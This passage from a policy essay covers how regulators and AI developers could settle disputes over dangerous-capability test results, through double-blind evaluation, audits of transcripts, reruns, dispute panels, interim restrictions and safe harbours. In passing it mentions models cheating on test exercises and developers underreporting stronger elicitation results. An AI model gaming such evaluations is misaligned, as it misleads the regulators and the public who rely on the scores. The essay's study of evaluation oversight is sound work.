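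Technology can protect the exercises while the test runs. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had let outside organisations test one of its models inside a sealed computing environment. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the testers ran unpublished prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

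This would suit a faithful rerun or a test with new exercises, since the regulator could keep its tasks secret and the developer could keep its weights. It wouldn't replace the audit, because a developer who can't see the answers can't tell whether the model cheated. A hacking test with many networked computers would also be harder to seal than a set of prompts.

Some exercises will leak anyway. The regulator should retire the ones it has disclosed and keep enough in reserve to replace them. If the developer's experts saw only the 38 solved exercises and a sample of ten failures, the regulator would have to replace 48 of its 100 exercises, which would be burdensome but manageable.

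### Who decides and who pays

Neither the regulator nor a reviewer chosen by the developer should judge whether the regulator's successes were valid. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a structurally separate reviewer with guaranteed access to the information it needs. A panel of three technical experts could decide whether successes were genuine, whether a rerun matched the original and whether new exercises were equally difficult. The regulator would still decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs, subject to the relevance hearing and the courts.

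Finding three independent experts may be difficult because so many people in the field have worked for AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and have an oversight body inspect auditors and revoke their credentials for serious failures. Uuk would ban current ties to AI developers immediately but wait until August 2028 to restrict people with recent ties, so that technical staff could move from industry into testing. It would make sense for a dispute panel to exclude from the start anyone who recently worked for the company involved, but not everyone who has worked for a competitor.

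The panel also needs a way to respond to obstruction. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and the same principle should apply to regulators. If the developer won't provide the model, the panel could treat the developer's finding that the capability is absent as unsupported. If the regulator won't let even a cleared auditor see the transcripts, the regulator's finding that the capability is present should lapse.

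The tests themselves may be fairly cheap. Irregular paid roughly $100 a run for its hardest challenges. At that price, running 100 exercises three times each would cost about $30,000. If the 38 successful transcripts contain 380,000 words and an auditor reads 250 words a minute, one reading takes about 25 hours. Two auditors charging $200 an hour each would cost about $10,000, plus their fees for investigating suspicious cases.

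A large developer can afford $40,000, but a small one may not be able to pay that as well as its own experts and lawyers. Some testing and audit requirements would apply only to large companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's plan for mandatory testing would cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, if their models also exceeded a training-compute threshold. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. But a small company could still have to contest a positive finding under another law.

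The regulator should pay for the audit of its own positive finding, since it should have checked the successes behind that finding anyway. The developer could pay for the faithful rerun and get its money back if the finding failed. A common fund could cover the rerun and an expert for small developers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pool money to pay for independent assessments, and some of that money could fund disputes.

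Reviewing an evaluation is sometimes cheaper than repeating it. To study the worst uses people might make of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, OpenAI trained the model further to see how dangerous it could become. Repeating this training would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results instead. It changed its process in response to their comments and explained why it rejected some of their recommendations. A small regulator could do the same, though a review can only suggest that a stronger method might find more, not show that it would.

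### The model's status during a dispute

A process that allows five working days to hand over the evidence, ten for an audit and ten for a rerun would take five weeks. Attackers may use the model if it stays on sale during that time, but if the regulator removes it immediately and the finding is false, the developer could lose a large share of the model's useful life.

Whether to restrict the model depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the possible harm. Given the earlier 20% chance that the capability is present, an unaudited positive result with a 20% false positive rate raises the chance to about 33%, or odds of 1:2. Restricting the model is then worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model in use would do more than twice as much harm as restricting a safe one for the same period. If a successful audit reduces the false positive rate to 2%, the odds become 5:1, and restriction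 is worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model in use would do more than a fifth as much harm as restricting a safe one.

A positive finding should lead to quick but limited restrictions. The regulator might require closer monitoring, block new accounts or limit the model to trusted customers, and remove it completely only if these measures would not contain the danger. The restrictions would lapse if the regulator missed its deadline for providing the evidence. They would stay in force if the developer delayed the audit, so it couldn't extend its sales by delaying.

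Under a graduated rule, the government might have responded to the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by first monitoring Fable 5 more closely while someone checked the jailbreak. But if officials had good evidence that a foreign intelligence service was about to get access to Mythos 5, monitoring alone would not have been enough. The government should therefore keep an emergency power, but be required to provide a summary of its evidence within a few days of using it.

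If a developer has found that a capability is absent and the regulator only wants to retest, the model should normally stay available. The regulator hasn't yet shown that the capability is present, and if a planned retest were enough to suspend a model, the regulator could suspend any product by announcing one. Publishing the weights is different because the developer can't withdraw them later. The developer should wait for the retest to finish before publishing them, but the regulator should have a firm deadline, such as 20 working days, after which the developer can publish.

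### Incentives and the safe harbour

A developer that expects trouble from a positive finding has a reason to test weakly, and its own staff may not stop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of 12 companies and gave seven of them a zero on the criterion of involving internal auditors. Heavy fines for every mistaken negative finding would discourage careless testing, but they would also punish a developer that had searched thoroughly and still missed the capability through bad luck.

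A *safe harbour* would protect a developer from fines if it had made a sufficient effort to find the capability and had disclosed that effort. The developer could still be required to add new safeguards, because the danger to the public is the same however hard the developer looked.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capability is present. If it is, a cheap test that costs $100,000 detects it 40% of the time, and a thorough test that costs $1 million detects it 80% of the time. If the developer misses the capability, the regulator finds it half the time and imposes a $30 million fine. The developer must spend $20 million on safeguards whoever finds it. The table shows the developer's average total cost.

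| Developer's choice | No safe harbour | Safe harbour for thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | $4.7 million | $4.7 million |
| Thorough test | $5.2 million | $4.6 million |

The safe harbour makes thorough testing slightly cheaper than careless testing. It lowers the fine needed to achieve this from more than about $43 million to about $28 million.

But the result depends heavily on the regulator's ability to run good retests, which a safe harbour cannot replace. If the regulator found only one in ten of the capabilities that developers missed, the cheap test would cost an average of $2.3 million and the thorough one $4.3 million, even with the safe harbour. The fine would have to reach about $195 million before the thorough test became the cheaper choice.

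To qualify for the protection, the developer should have to use the strongest methods in the elicitation set, show how its scores changed with larger budgets, and prove that its test detects the capability in a model known to have it. It should also have to disclose its best internal methods. If its engineers had a scaffold that scored 35% and the developer reported only 12%, it would lose the protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and random checks of company logs, either of which might expose the unreported result.

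Developers might do no more than meet the minimum standard that the safe harbour requires. Regulators can reduce this problem by updating the standard as methods improve, but they shouldn't apply a new standard to tests that a developer finished before the change.

The protection should cover only the regulator's own penalties. In its proposed framework for advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) argues that complying with a federal system should not by itself give a company immunity under state law. Likewise, a hospital whose network was attacked should be able to sue even if the developer had tested the model thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues use "safe harbour" differently, to mean protecting auditors and researchers who test in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. The two protections could coexist.

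A regulator who fears blame for missing a danger may keep testing until something succeeds, or count doubtful successes. Declaring the number of tests limits the search, and the audit makes doubtful successes less useful. Publishing how many findings each regulator withdraws would add some pressure to be careful. But if the record counts only withdrawn findings, regulators may stop looking for capabilities that are hard to prove, so it should also include capabilities that they missed and someone else later demonstrated.

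Governments may also favour or punish particular companies. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Dario Amodei supports giving the government power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Using the same elicitation set for every company's comparable models would help, because a regulator could not then save its strongest methods for a company it disliked.

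### The 12% and 38% dispute in both orders

Suppose the developer tests first. It reports a score of 12%, states its scaffold and token budget, and finds that the capability is absent. The regulator declares that it will simulate a criminal group with $500,000 and run one stronger test, spending up to $100 per exercise. The model solves 38 exercises. The regulator's reviewers reject three of these solutions because the model cheated, and the remaining 35 support a finding that the capability is present.

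The developer receives the evidence and asks for an audit, which rejects one more success. The developer then asks for a faithful rerun, in which the model solves 105 of 300 exercises (35%), so the finding stands. At the relevance hearing, the developer uses its 12% result to argue that amateurs would get much less out of the model, so the regulator concentrates on safeguards against organised criminals. The developer has to add these safeguards in any case, but it pays no fine if its original effort qualified for the safe harbour. A simple scaffold and a modest budget would probably not qualify.

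If the regulator tests first, it gets the same 35 valid successes. The developer responds with its 12% result, but the panel doesn't treat this weaker retest as a challenge to the finding. The audit and rerun proceed as before, with the same results. The safe harbour doesn't apply, because the developer never made a mistaken negative finding.

Suppose the audit leaves only 29 valid successes out of 100. The regulator has not shown that the model can reach the 30% threshold, so any restrictions end, whichever side tested first. The developer can't claim that the capability is absent either, because 29% is too close to the threshold. The status is "not shown", and the developer's 12% result doesn't change that, because the better test came much closer to 30%.

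The developer could try to resolve the doubt by running a larger test with the regulator's method. On 1,000 new exercises, a score of 27.5% or lower would support the claim that the model's true success rate with that method is below 30%. If the true rate were 25%, the model would score that low about 97% of the time. The developer would still have to address the other methods in the elicitation set.
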